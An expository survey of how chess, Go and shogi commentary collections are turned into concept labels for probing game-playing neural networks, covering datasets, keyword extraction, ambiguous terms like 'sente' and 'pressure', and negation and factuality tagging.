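# Game commentary as a source of labels for strategic concepts in chess and Go

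## Why written commentary is used to label strategic concepts

Game commentary is the written explanation that players, teachers and reviewers attach to a game of chess or Go, usually move by move. Researchers who study game-playing neural networks want to know whether a network that plays well contains anything that corresponds to the ideas people use to explain the game, such as a plan, a threat or pressure. To find out, they need board positions labeled by whether a given idea is present. The rules of chess and Go don't supply these labels, but commentators often mention the ideas, so researchers extract labels from their commentary.

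A single comment shows both the appeal and the difficulty of using commentary to label strategic concepts. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a grid, normally 19 by 19, and each tries to control more territory than the other. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) includes a reviewer's comment on a game played on a smaller 9 by 9 board. The reviewer writes "Bad shape", where shape means roughly how well a group of stones is arranged. The reviewer then recommends a solid defensive move for White at c8, "leaving no weaknesses or sente moves for black". A sente move is one that the opponent has to answer.

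A program that searches this comment for Go terms will find "shape" and "sente" and mark the position as a positive example of both. The "shape" label is about half right, because the reviewer did judge the shape on the board but judged it bad, and a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish praise from criticism. The "sente" label is worse, because the reviewer is describing the board that would have arisen if White had played at c8, where Black has no sente moves. A human reader can infer that Black does have some on the real board, since otherwise the advice would be pointless, so the label may well be correct. But the program didn't make that inference, and it would have wrongly produced the same label if the reviewer had praised White's actual move for leaving Black no sente moves.

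A comment label is a yes-or-no mark of whether a concept applies to a position, derived from what someone wrote about that position. The alternative is a rule label, which a fixed program computes from the board alone. Given the problems with commentary described above, rule labels are the obvious choice for some concepts.

### Three grades of concept

Some concepts follow directly from the rules. In chess, a king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it. Under Article 3.9 of the official laws, as reproduced in a Chess Stack Exchange post, this is true even if the attacking piece could not legally move because it would expose its own king.

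Atari in Go is just as exact. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the group is captured and removed from the board. An atari is a move that leaves an enemy group with exactly one liberty, threatening to capture it on the next turn. In *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026) built 1,000 pairs of positions that differ only in the location of one stone. A certain move is atari in one position but not in the other, where the target group has an extra liberty. A program can label every pair correctly by counting liberties, without any human judgement.

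Other concepts are not in the rules of the game, but a programmer can approximate them. Tomlin and colleagues define a wall in Go as four or more stones of one colour in a connected row or column. A player might well use the word for three stones, or for a line with a bend in it. They define an eye as an empty area that stones of one colour completely surround. A surrounded group is typically safe from capture once it has two eyes. Their program rejects any area with an enemy stone in it, so it misses eyes that contain dead stones, which can no longer escape capture. Tomlin and colleagues warn that their definitions may not match players' intuitions.

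Chess concepts also vary in how easy they are to define in code. A short program can identify a passed pawn, which is a pawn that no opposing pawn can stop from advancing to the eighth rank, with little room for disagreement. King safety, or how exposed a king is to attack, requires many more decisions. The chess program Stockfish 8 calculates it from the number and type of enemy pieces that attack squares around the king, the strength of the king's shelter and the number of pawns nearby, with a penalty if the king stands on a flank without pawns. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used functions like this as their concepts when they examined AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing system. They call the choice of Stockfish 8 as ground truth "arbitrary". Another program, or another version of Stockfish, would give different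 values, and no individual grandmaster's judgement coincides with Stockfish's.

They also point to a subtler problem with "threats". Stockfish scores these by combining which threats are present with an estimate of how much each one matters. If a network's internals match that score poorly, the network may not compute threats, or it may compute them but value them differently.

Pressure, initiative and plan in chess, and sente and influence in Go, have no agreed definition. They are strategic concepts in the strict sense, meaning that players use them to explain positions but the rules of the game do not define them. A chess player has the initiative when they can keep making threats that the opponent cannot ignore, but applying this definition requires a judgment about which threats a player can safely ignore. Pressure is even less precise, since pieces can bear down on a weak point for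 many moves without ever threatening to win it. A plan may not be visible on the board, because two players can reach the same position with different intentions. Tomlin and colleagues did not try to write rules for sente or influence, and they describe rule-writing as "essentially impossible for many game concepts".

Go sources differ on what "sente" and "initiative" mean. Nordic Go Dojo, a Go teaching site, distinguishes a "sente move", which the opponent must answer, from "having sente", which describes a whole position where it is your turn and nothing on the board is urgent. The *Computer Go Glossary*, on a University of Alberta site, gives both senses under one entry. In a 2011 thread on Sensei's Library's *Forum for Sente Nature*, the Go author Robert Jasiek objected strongly to the site's redirect from "initiative" to "sente". He uses "initiative" to mean a player's successive sente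 moves together with the chance to start playing elsewhere, a meaning the redirect lost. A programmer would have to choose a definition before encoding either term.

### What an engine's score leaves out

There is an obvious objection to all this. Computers play both games far better than any commentator, so why not ask the computer?

An engine is a program that evaluates positions and finds strong moves. Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero do this for chess, and KataGo does it for Go. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* observes that people have mostly drawn on engines' knowledge by getting evaluations of positions or moves. Chess evaluations are traditionally given in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means an advantage worth one pawn. The unit no longer has this literal meaning in Stockfish, whose FAQ says that an advantage of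 1.0 pawns now means a 50% chance of winning, and 0.0 means that both sides have equal chances and a draw is nearly certain. Notes from the University at Buffalo add that centipawn values are specific to each program, and that AlphaZero instead used an expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw.

An engine's evaluation is a single number for who stands better, whatever the unit. Suppose an engine gives White +1.0 in two positions. In one, the position is quiet and White has an extra pawn. In the other, White is a pawn down but has a strong attack against the black king. A commentator would describe the two positions in very different words, and researchers want those words as labels. *GameCommBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written commentary on games, lists "How good is this move?" and "Why was it played?" as separate questions for a commentator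 to answer, and the engine's number answers only the first.

Stockfish 8 calculated its score from named parts, including material, mobility, space, threats and king safety, so the parts partly explained the score. But each part is a programmer's approximation, with the problems described above, and none is called "pressure" or "plan". Stockfish has since moved to a neural network evaluation, which is much less tied to material, according to its FAQ.

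Engines can be more useful when the search is more specific. Chen and colleagues wanted examples of atari that are not sente, meaning threats to capture that the opponent can safely ignore. They searched for positions in which, after the atari, KataGo rated the opponent's best reply at least 4 points above the move that saves the threatened stones. In one example, Black threatens two white stones, but White gains more by giving them up and playing elsewhere. Black's estimated chance of winning drops to about 1%, compared with 50% if Black had played at an important point instead. Across all 500 such positions, the player's average win rate was 3.8% after the atari and 47.9% after the better move.

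This is a good label for one kind of sente, and the line between concepts that can and can't be programmed is evidently not fixed. But it worked because Chen and colleagues first reduced "sente" to a narrow question, whether ignoring a threat to capture loses more than answering it, and then used KataGo's values to settle it. It is hard to see what the equivalent question would be for pressure. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) comes closest to trying to find one. Its explanations are small programs that return true or false for a board, and the one for a knight move in a 1980 game between Karpov and Ermenkov combines material balance, king safety and "attacking pressure". The evaluation measures how well the explanation generalizes, but not whether chess players would agree that the program has captured pressure. Checking that would require positions that chess players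 have said contain pressure.

### What the labels are for

Researchers want positions labeled with strategic concepts mainly to study the inner workings of policy networks. A policy network is a neural network that takes a position and outputs a preference over moves, typically a probability for each one. The position passes through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. In the AlphaZero network that McGrath and colleagues studied, every layer has 16,384 activations, and nobody can identify a concept just by looking at them.

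A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to do it. Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, set out the steps for Hex, a game in which each player tries to build a chain of pieces across the board. They label a set of boards with the presence or absence of a concept, run the boards through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train the probe to predict the label from those activations alone. The network itself stays as it was. For a yes-or-no concept, the probe computes

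p = σ(w · z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here z is the list of activations, w gives each activation a weight, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and b. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier could compute the concept from other information in the activations, so its success would reveal little about the network.

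The usual measure of a probe's performance on positions it has not seen is ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random position with the concept above a random one without it. If a probe gives two positions with the concept 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it 0.6 and 0.2, the position with the concept scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.4 against 0.6), so the ROC AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. ROC AUC does not depend on the cutoff between yes and no or on how rare the concept is, which is useful when most comments leave out most concepts.

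Lovering and colleagues warn that a network may encode information without using it, so even a high probe score shows only that a concept can be read from the activations. It does not show whether the concept affects the network's choice of move.

The Hex researchers could generate their own labeled examples. For each concept, they placed a known pattern of pieces at different positions on an empty board and added random enemy pieces until they had 2,500 boards. For the negative examples, they scattered the pattern's own pieces. No such pattern exists for pressure or initiative. Researchers can also use collections already sorted by concept. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) uses STS, a chess test set, and reports that human concepts fade in the deeper layers of the network it examines. But a sorted collection covers only the themes its compilers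 chose, while commentary covers whatever players found worth writing about, and hundreds of thousands of comments already exist. That is why Tomlin and colleagues trained probes to predict the words in Go comments, rather than relying on concepts that a program could compute, as McGrath and colleagues had.

Probing experiments use comment labels for both training and testing. A wrong label pushes the probe's weights in the wrong direction during training, and it can make a correct answer count as a mistake during testing. For example, if the commentator didn't mention pressure that exists in a position, a probe that detects the pressure is marked wrong. A low ROC AUC may therefore mean that the network lacks the concept, or only that the labels are poor.

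The errors have three sources. Commentators omit what readers can already see, and Tomlin and colleagues note that atari and eyes often go unmentioned for this reason. Commentators also use terms inconsistently, so "sente" may mean different things in different comments. Finally, many write after the game is over, which can lead to hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

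## What the annotated chess and Go collections contain

The existing collections include players' notes on their own games, teachers' corrections and a YouTuber's narration. They differ widely in who is commenting, for whom and when, and these differences affect how often a commentator omits a concept, uses a term loosely or already knows the result. The collections also differ greatly in how precisely they link the text to the board.

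In most written chess commentary, the file format links each comment to a position. Portable Game Notation (PGN) is a plain-text format that lists a game's moves in order, and an annotator can add a comment in braces after any move. A program can replay the moves up to the comment and recover the exact position. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) used this method to pair comments with positions on a large scale.

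A comment attached to a move may describe the position before the move or the one after it. A player who writes that they didn't want to retreat the knight is describing the position before, while an annotator who writes that Black's king has lost its shelter is describing the position after. Feng and colleagues pair each comment with the last move and a stack of recent positions, which works for a system that matches text to games. A researcher who wants to label a single position has to choose between the position before the move and the one after, and no rule fits every comment.

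### Players on their own games

*Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games* (Jhamtani, Gangal and colleagues, 2018) presents a dataset of 298,008 pairs of moves and comments from 11,578 games, or about 26 comments per game. The games come from GameKnot, an online chess forum where players annotate their own games. The average comment is 20.55 words long, but 23% have five words or fewer, and a remark like "The most logical move." contains no strategic concept for a program to extract.

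Self-annotation has an advantage for labeling plans because only the player knows which plan they had in mind. In the appendix to *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, one player explains that a move was meant to defend a pawn and indirectly threaten the black queen. An engine might find both ideas on the board, but its analysis wouldn't show whether the player had thought of them. The players also tend to know how the game ended. One writes, "Somehow, the game I should have lost turned around in my favor."

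The irregular language of the comments is a disadvantage, because a keyword search would miss a concept whose name is misspelled. *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019), which uses the same data, describes the comments as "very freewheeling in grammar and morphology". The published examples include "diagnol" for "diagonal" and "a-paw" for "a-pawn".

Some comments also cover several moves at once. One comment follows five moves, so if it mentioned pressure, there would be no way to tell which of the five positions it meant. Jhamtani and colleagues left these comments out of their analysis. They split longer comments into sentences and treated each sentence as a separate example with the same board. This makes sense for training a commentary generator, but it is risky for labels. If the first sentence mentions the initiative and the second doesn't, the same position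 becomes both a positive and a negative example unless the researcher rejoins the sentences.

Jhamtani and colleagues defined six categories of comment to see what players write about. Two annotators labeled 1,000 comments by hand. The researchers labeled the rest automatically, with 65% to 90% accuracy depending on the category, so the shares below are estimates.

| Category | What the sentence is about | Share of sentences |
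|---|---|---|
| Direct description | What the move does, such as attacking the queen | 31.4% |
| Planning or rationale | Why the player chose the move and what should follow | 31.2% |
| General comment | Chess advice, players, tournaments, emotional remarks | 29.9% |
| Contextual information | The state of the whole game, such as who is likely to win | 12.6% |
| Move quality | Whether the move is good or bad | 8.0% |
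| Comparison | How the move compares with the alternatives | 3.7% |

The shares add up to 116.8% because a sentence can belong to more than one category. For example, a remark that a check gains time for a pawn's advance counts as both description and quality. According to the appendix, few texts have more than one category, but if every sentence has one or two, about 17% must have two.

Strategic concepts probably appear mostly in the planning and contextual information categories. General comments, which make up almost a third of the sentences, often have nothing to do with the board. Jhamtani and colleagues give the example "Protect Calvin, Hobbs". *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* excludes this category from its experiments because the comments depend on knowledge from outside the game. Anyone building labels has reason to do the same, because otherwise an unrelated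 comment that doesn't contain the word "pressure" will count as evidence that the position has none.

*Exploring Collaboration Between a Language and a Non-Language Agent* (Harini, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes this collection as 90,000 annotated games from Lichess, a different chess site. Both the source and the number of games contradict the original paper.

### Teachers and professionals

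The largest Go collection discussed here comes from the Go Teaching Ladder, created by Jean-loup Gailly and Bill Hosken. From 1994 to 2016, members submitted their games and volunteers reviewed them, following written guidelines. The reviewers ranged from amateurs to professionals. Each had to have a higher rating than the player, but a beginner's reviewer could still be fairly weak.

Tomlin and colleagues collected about 10,000 of these games. The 9,524 that used the full 19 by 19 board have 458,182 comments, or about 48 per game, nearly twice the GameKnot figure. The median comment is 14 words long, which can't be compared directly with GameKnot's mean of 20.55 words because a few long comments can raise a mean.

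The intended reader is usually the person who played the game. A teacher has reason to concentrate on what that player got wrong and skip what they already understand, so the choice of concepts depends on the pupil as well as the position. Teachers also write a lot about moves the pupil should have played. Many files contain variations, which are sequences of moves that weren't played in the game. Tomlin and colleagues don't use these, but comments on the actual moves can still describe hypothetical positions, like the advice about c8 in the example of "sente" above.

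The ladder closed in 2016, the year DeepMind published AlphaGo, so almost all of the reviewers wrote without a superhuman Go program to consult. Their comments reflect people's own understanding of the game, including mistakes that such a program could have caught.

Professional commentary at this scale is harder to find in English. The best comparison comes from shogi, or Japanese chess, in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. In *A Japanese Chess Commentary Corpus*, Mori, Richardson and colleagues collected 742,286 sentences of commentary on 6,514 professional matches. Professional players and writers wrote this commentary for fans following the matches online, where each comment appeared with the current position. They explained moves, evaluated the position and predicted what would come next, which suggests they usually wrote without knowing the result.

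The writing is much cleaner than on GameKnot. Mori and colleagues checked 100 random sentences and found no typos or grammatical errors. But 12 of the 100 were only phrases, such as "a practical move", and a reader may have to guess whether the missing subject is the move or the whole game. The commentators commented on only 37.8% of positions, with an average of 2.7 sentences on each.

Mori and colleagues tagged 2,508 sentences by hand, using 21 types of expression. Separate tags mark strategy names, defensive formations, and evaluations of a move, of the whole board and of one aspect of the board. No tag is specific to an idea like pressure or initiative, so the tags narrow the search for a strategic concept but don't identify it.

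In *Annotating Modality Expressions and Event Factuality for a Japanese Chess Commentary Corpus*, Matsuyoshi, Kameko and colleagues tagged whether the events in these comments actually happened. Excluding function words and parts of longer expressions, there were 3,960 mentions of events. Of these, 707 (18%) were imaginary, as in "if White defends here, Black will have a hard time", and another 140 were events the commentator said definitely did not happen. A keyword search would count both kinds as descriptions of the real game. Only one person did the tagging. The share of imaginary events could well be higher in Go reviews, since a teacher's job includes showing better moves.

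### Books, studies and mixed collections

Chess books offer more careful explanations, but far fewer are ready to use as data. *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses 75 positions from a move-by-move textbook by Irving Chernev and 50 from a Lichess study of tournament games. A Lichess study is a set of games or lessons that a user annotates and shares.

Hebbar and colleagues removed bare lists of moves, one-word verdicts and filler from the comments, then had a language model split the rest into atomic claims, single statements that someone can check separately. Each claim includes the moves that lead to the position it describes, so a claim about a hypothetical position stays attached to that position. The researchers rejected annotations that contradicted an engine, and human experts reviewed what remained. In a sample, the experts found the list of claims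 complete for about nine positions in ten. This is the most carefully prepared human commentary of any collection here, but 125 positions are too few to train a probe on thousands of activations and would be more useful for testing one.

Feng and colleagues built the ChessGPT corpus, which has 245,000 annotated games and 1.3 million pairs of boards and text. They count seven sources, although their appendix names only six: Lichess studies, GameKnot, two smaller websites, and two commercial products, ChessPublishing and Mega Database 2023. They did not release the commercial material, so the public collection is smaller than these totals. Because it includes GameKnot games, it may overlap with the collection of Jhamtani and colleagues. A researcher who trains a probe on one and tests it on the other should check for duplicates first.

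Games average only about five comments, which vary widely in quality and purpose. Feng and colleagues reproduce part of a Lichess study on the Traxler Counter-Attack, a chess opening. The file lists no players, date or result, and the annotator seems to have chosen the moves to teach the opening rather than to record a real game. Some comments are useful, such as a note that a knight is pinned. But in the first comment, the annotator greets readers and asks them to click a heart if they like the study. This comment comes before the first move, so a program that pairs every comment with a board position would use it as a label for the starting position.

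### Narrated games on video

A video has no move list, so matching its transcript to positions takes much more work. Feng and colleagues collected about 83,000 chess videos with timed transcripts and reconstructed the positions from the video frames. Their software finds the chessboard on the screen, cuts it into 64 squares, identifies the piece on each one, and predicts whose turn it is. A mistake at any of these steps can pair the words with the wrong position.

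The transcripts contain errors. In the sample that Feng and colleagues print, the player Ian Nepomniachtchi becomes "janna pomniacci", and the Kan variation of the Sicilian Defense becomes "con". The text also comes in fragments of a few seconds, some of which contain only a move, so the name of a concept could be in one fragment and the move it explains in the next.

Harini and colleagues took a different approach with Agadmator-2K, a collection of 1,900 games narrated on the YouTube channel Agadmator. It contains about 500 hours of video, or 16 minutes per game. Since they had the moves of each game in PGN, they could align the narration with a known sequence instead of reading the board from the screen. They did this in four steps:

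1. The speech-recognition model Whisper transcribes the narration.
2. A program aligns the video's timestamps with the move list, using a sliding window to keep track of the current move.
3. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, uses the move list to mark which moves each segment of the transcript refers to.
4. The program keeps a segment only if its moves are in exactly the same order as in the game, and discards any retries or out-of-order narration.

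The last step discards passages in which the narrator shows what would have happened after a different move and then returns to the game, because the narration is no longer in order. This should remove many comments about positions that never arose, but it may also remove some of the best explanations of why a player chose one move over another. The remaining segments can still refer to more than one move, so this method ties comments to moves less precisely than the braces in a PGN file do.

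A single narrator is likely to use "initiative" more consistently than the thousands of forum members who contributed to the larger collections. But a probe trained on this collection would learn what Agadmator calls the initiative, and other players may disagree with him.

### Symbols instead of words

Annotators can also label moves and positions with symbols or codes instead of prose. In chess, "!!" marks a brilliant move, "!" a good one, "!?" an interesting one, "?!" a dubious one, "?" a mistake and "??" a blunder. PGN also has numeric codes for judgments about positions, including separate codes for White and Black having the initiative.

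A code for the initiative avoids several problems with written comments. It has no synonyms or misspellings, it can't occur in a phrase like "no initiative", and it identifies which side has the initiative. But the annotator still decides what counts as having the initiative and whether to mark it. The more familiar symbols indicate only a move's quality, so "!!" may mark an attack, a defensive resource or an endgame trick.

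They are also sparse. The dataset for *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* (2024) covers 8,574 games from the 624 most popular Lichess studies. Users had marked 820 moves "!!" and 1,637 "!", and another 4,518 had some other non-negative annotation. Together, these average less than one per game, and all the "!!" marks come from 158 studies.

Symbols in online game records may come from chess programs rather than people. Feng and colleagues note that some records include evaluations by such programs, and their sample from a fast Lichess game has "?!" and "??" after several moves. The site's engine probably added these marks, so labels taken from them would only repeat its evaluations.

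The table below compares the collections by size, author, audience, timing and unit of text.

| Collection | Size | Author | Audience | Timing | Unit of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameKnot, from Jhamtani and colleagues | 298,008 comments, 11,578 chess games | Mostly the players themselves | Other forum users | Usually after the game | Comment on one move, sometimes several |
| Go Teaching Ladder, from Tomlin and colleagues | 458,182 comments, 9,524 Go games | Volunteers rated above the player | The player who submitted the game | After the game | Comment on one move |
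| Shogi commentary, from Mori and colleagues | 742,286 sentences, 6,514 matches | Professional players and writers | Shogi fans | Apparently during the match | Sentences on one position |
| Textbook and study positions, from Hebbar and colleagues | 125 chess positions | Chernev and Lichess annotators | Learners and study readers | After the game | Atomic claims about one move |
| ChessGPT annotated games, from Feng and colleagues | 1.3 million comments, 245,000 games | Forum users, study authors, professional annotators | Varies by source | Usually after the game; some lessons have no real game | Comment on one move |
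| ChessGPT videos, from Feng and colleagues | About 83,000 videos | YouTube presenters | YouTube viewers | Varies | Timed transcript fragment |
| Agadmator-2K, from Harini and colleagues | 1,900 chess games, about 500 hours | One YouTube narrator | YouTube viewers | After the game | Transcript segment on one or more moves |
| Lichess move symbols, from *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess* | 6,975 marks that are not negative, 8,574 games | Lichess users | Study readers | Varies | Symbol on one move |

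## How a comment becomes a label, and where inconsistent terms break it

To turn a comment into a label, a researcher has to decide which position the text describes, which words name the concept, what those words mean in that sentence, and whether the commentator is claiming that the concept is present in the position and for which player. A mistake in any of these decisions can produce a wrong label even when the commentator was right about the position.

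Suppose an annotator writes after a Black move in a chess game, "If White ignores the threat, Black gets pressure on the c-file" (a file is a column of the board). A human reader learns that Black is threatening something now and will get pressure if White doesn't respond. The reader also assumes that Black doesn't have the pressure yet. Researchers have extracted information from comments with keyword searches, trained classifiers and language models, and these methods would give this comment different labels.

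### Attaching the text to a position

Whether a label is attached to the board before or after a move matters most when the move creates or removes the concept. If an annotator writes that Black's last move broke a pin, the pin exists only in the position before that move. A researcher who always labels the later position will mark it as containing a pin when the pin is gone.

The program behind *ChessQA* (2025), a set of chess questions for testing language models, stores each comment with the positions before and after the move, so someone can read the text before choosing between them. Hebbar and colleagues have a language model choose separately for each claim. They instruct it to use the position after the move for claims about what the move does, as in "Bg5 pins the knight", and about the opponent's replies. It uses the position before the move for claims about where the pieces stood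 and what else the same player could have played. When the text is unclear, the model tries both.

Trying both positions makes sense for Hebbar and colleagues, who want to know whether a claim is true on a reasonable reading. Using the result as a label is riskier, because the model may select whichever position happens to contain the concept.

The comment about pressure on the c-file applies to yet another position, the one that would arise if White played an irrelevant move and Black then carried out the threat. Unless the annotator wrote those moves down, the researcher has no position to attach the label to.

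### Choosing the words to search for

The keyword method is the simplest way to get labels from text, and Tomlin and colleagues used it for their Go comments. They took a list of Go terms from the website Sensei's Library and kept the 30 that appear most often in the comments. Their program turns each comment into a vector of 30 numbers, with a one for each term that appears in the comment and a zero for each term that doesn't. The comment about "bad shape" and "sente moves" gets two ones and 28 zeros.

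This takes almost no computation, and anyone can reproduce it. Keeping only frequent terms helps ensure that a probe has enough positive examples to learn from. The most common terms each appear in more than 15,000 comments, or about 3% of the total.

The program searches for words, but the same concept can appear in many grammatical forms. Tomlin and colleagues also recorded 60 control words for comparison, most of them unrelated to Go. These include "stones", "looking" and "wanted", so the program apparently doesn't reduce words to a base form. If it treats the Go terms the same way, it won't count "two eyes" as a mention of "eye". The list of Go terms contains "connected" but not "connect" or "connection".

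*ChessQA* adds a second stage to the keyword search. A program first looks for terms from tactics, strategy and endgames, and skips any comment of fewer than five words. Simple rules then discard generic text. Finally, a language model checks each remaining comment against the positions, the move and the game so far, and keeps only those that relate directly to the position or the move.

This should remove greetings and general advice, which would otherwise produce absurd labels, but it doesn't establish whether the concept is present. The c-file comment has more than five words and is clearly about the position, so it would probably pass both stages with "pressure" still among its keywords.

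A researcher also has to choose how general the terms should be. *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) argues that chess concepts such as forks and king safety are often too abstract for a player to act on. Labels can also be too abstract. A single "pressure" label does not distinguish a rook facing a weak pawn from three pieces aimed at a king. "Pressure on the c-file" is more precise, but far fewer comments will contain it.

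### Inconsistent terms

The table below gives Tomlin and colleagues' rough definitions of some of their 30 terms and the problem each term causes for a keyword search.

| Term | Rough definition | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Me | Another word for eye | Usually the English pronoun |
| Up | Toward the center of the board | Also in "give up" and "end up" |
| Point | A location on the board, or the score | Also in "at this point" |
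| Force | Requiring immediate response | Overlaps with "sente"; also means strength |
| Sente | Initiative | Describes a move or a whole position |
| Gote | Loss of initiative | One player's gote can be the other's sente |
| Alive | Cannot be captured | Same idea as "life" |
| Life | Inability to be captured | Same idea as "alive" |
| Moyo | Sphere of influence | Overlaps with "influence" |

"Me" is a Japanese word for an eye in Go, but a volunteer who writes it to a pupil in English nearly always means themselves. When a program picks Go terms by how often they appear, a word that is rare in its Go sense can qualify because of its ordinary English sense, which is probably how "me" made the list. Tomlin and colleagues recognize that words like "me" and "up" have several meanings, and their probes predict these words poorly.

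Researchers can easily drop words like this. Chess has a similar problem with abbreviations. In the appendix to their paper, Jhamtani and colleagues print a comment in which a player hopes that "his b will be on a better diagnol", where "b" means bishop. In another comment, "b" could mean the b-file. A language model can usually use the context to distinguish these meanings.

A word that has several meanings within the game is much harder to deal with. Tomlin and colleagues describe sente as "a general state of influence or tempo" in their introduction and as "initiative" in their word list. Neither description distinguishes a sente move from having sente.

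Go commentary uses "sente" in two senses. In "This move is sente, so White must answer", it means that the move requires a reply, while in "Black has sente and takes the last open corner", it means that it is Black's turn and nothing is urgent. A keyword search gives both positions the same label, so a probe has to find one set of weights that covers both ideas, even if the network represents each of them perfectly.

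"Threat" is no more consistent in chess. One player in the GameKnot collection writes of "threatening now white's e pawn for real", which implies that the earlier threat wasn't serious. When Hebbar and colleagues check claims, they accept that a move threatens something if the follow-up is legal, even if it wins no material. This sensibly avoids rejecting harmless remarks, but as a definition of "threat" it would cover a very large number of moves.

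They also tell the model not to take words like "forced" and "cannot" literally. A forced move is the only one that doesn't lose, though many others may be legal. The model still gets this wrong sometimes. Given the claim that White cannot prevent a knight from reaching b4, it found that the knight could still get there after several White replies, but concluded that the claim was false even though this supported it.

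The opposite problem is several words for one idea. A comment that uses only "eye" is a negative example for "me", the Japanese Go term for an eye, and vice versa. Two reviewers who agree about a position can therefore produce opposite labels. The same happens with "alive" and "life".

Merging synonyms into one label would probably help with "alive" and "life". Merging "eye" with "me" would do more harm than good, because it would add every comment in which the reviewer uses the pronoun. Whether to merge "moyo" and "influence" is less clear. A moyo is a large area that a player hopes to turn into territory, and influence makes this possible, so a player can have influence without having a moyo.

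The labels also lose information when two terms are opposites. If a reviewer writes that Black's sequence ends in gote, White has sente and is free to play elsewhere, but the program records a one for "gote" and a zero for "sente".

Reviewers also choose words to suit the reader's level. Tomlin and colleagues note that beginners learn about eyes, cuts and ladders, while stronger players study joseki (standard sequences of moves, usually in the corner) and good and bad shape. A reviewer may tell a beginner that a group "might still cause trouble" and tell an expert that it has "aji", the Japanese term for possibilities left in a position. The search finds aji only in the expert's review. A probe trained on these labels may partly learn to recognize stronger players' games, because the positions in them look different.

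English-speaking Go players also mix Japanese and English terms. A reviewer can write "tenuki" or "play elsewhere", and "fuseki" or "opening", but only the Japanese terms are on the list. A collection in several languages would need a translated list for each, and translations often don't match exactly.

### Pressure

Researchers can fix most of these problems by agreeing on a definition and applying it to the text. This doesn't work for "pressure" because chess players have no agreed test for it.

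Two annotators could disagree about whether Black has pressure on the c-file when a black rook on c8 attacks a white pawn on c3 that White defends twice. One might say there is pressure because White's pieces are tied to the pawn's defense, and the other might say there is none because the pawn is safe. They would still agree on where every piece is and what each one attacks, and probably on the best move.

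A programmer could settle the case by choosing a rule, such as requiring an open line to a target, more attackers than defenders, or a defender that cannot move without losing something. These rules pick out different sets of positions. The example meets the first rule but not the second, and whether it meets the third depends on the rest of the board.

Hebbar and colleagues largely avoid the question. They sort claims into categories, putting outposts, weak squares and open files under "positional", and pressure and initiative under "strategic", which they define as subjective or unverifiable. They instruct the model that splits comments into claims to leave out remarks such as "creates pressure", which they treat as tone rather than a fact about the position.

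This is reasonable for a system that checks facts, but it doesn't work for one meant to label pressure, because a careful extraction method is most likely to discard the concepts for which human commentary is most necessary.

### Whether the concept is really there

Even when everyone agrees on what a term means, a program has to work out what the commentator is claiming. "Black has the initiative", "Black has lost the initiative" and "Can Black take the initiative?" all contain the same term.

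Searching for a negative word near the term would improve the labels but still leave errors. It would detect the reviewer's denial in "leaving no weaknesses or sente moves for black", although that denial is about a position that never arose. It would miss denials made with "prevents", which is not a negative word, and it would wrongly reject "White cannot escape the pressure", where the pressure is real.

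Tomlin and colleagues say that comments often mention things that did not occur in the game. The 60 control words they recorded include "not", "if" and "would". The full set of 90 zeros and ones can therefore show that a comment contains both "not" and "sente", but it doesn't show whether "not" applies to "sente".

Matsuyoshi and colleagues tackled this problem directly in their tags for shogi commentary. They used three layers:

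1. Modality expressions are words that show how sure the commentator is, such as "may", "probably" and "if". There are 1,622 of these.
2. Event classes separate plain statements from questions, wishes and imaginary events.
3. Factuality tags apply only to plain statements and range from certainly true to certainly false, with "probably" and "possibly" on each side.

One of their examples shows why a single sentence can need several tags. The commentator says that Black's Mino castle, a formation of pieces that protects the king, has collapsed, so an exchange of rooks is likely to favor White. The annotator tagged the castle as certainly not there, its collapse as certain, the exchange as imaginary and White's gain as probable. A keyword search would record a Mino castle and a rook exchange, neither of which is in the position.

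The annotator tagged 2,646 of the 3,960 event mentions (67%) as certainly true. The other third or so don't describe something the commentator was sure had happened or was the case. The mentions include many ordinary moves, and the share could differ for strategic concepts. Still, the figure suggests that a keyword search might produce many wrong labels, even when the writers are professionals.

Tagging by hand is slow, so Matsuyoshi and colleagues tested whether a program could do it. They trained a simple tagger on 968 sentences and tested it on 1,072 sentences from another match. Their main measure was the F-measure, which combines precision P (the share of the program's tags that are correct) with recall R (the share of the true cases that it finds):

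F = 2PR / (P + R).

The tagger was fairly good at finding words that signal a denial, with an F-measure of 0.73. For words that signal a condition, such as "if", it scored 0.56 and found fewer than half of them. It did even worse at working out what these words imply about an event. It found only 15% of the events that certainly did not happen, and half of the events it tagged that way were mistagged, for an F-measure of 0.23.

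Later language models did much better. The final report on a follow-up project, KAKEN's *Modality analysis of Japanese texts*, describes an analyzer built on BERT, a 2018 language model. The analyzer's F-measures were 0.84 for modality expressions, 0.81 for event classes and 0.83 for factuality. These are overall scores, and 86% of the factuality tags in the collection are "certainly true", so the analyzer could score well on factuality while still missing many denials.

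The project also tried a second analyzer, which matched the events in a comment to positions that might arise from the current one and did not learn from the hand-made tags. Its accuracy was only 0.40, but the approach seems right for a comment like the one about the c-file, which describes pressure in a possible future position that an engine could work out.

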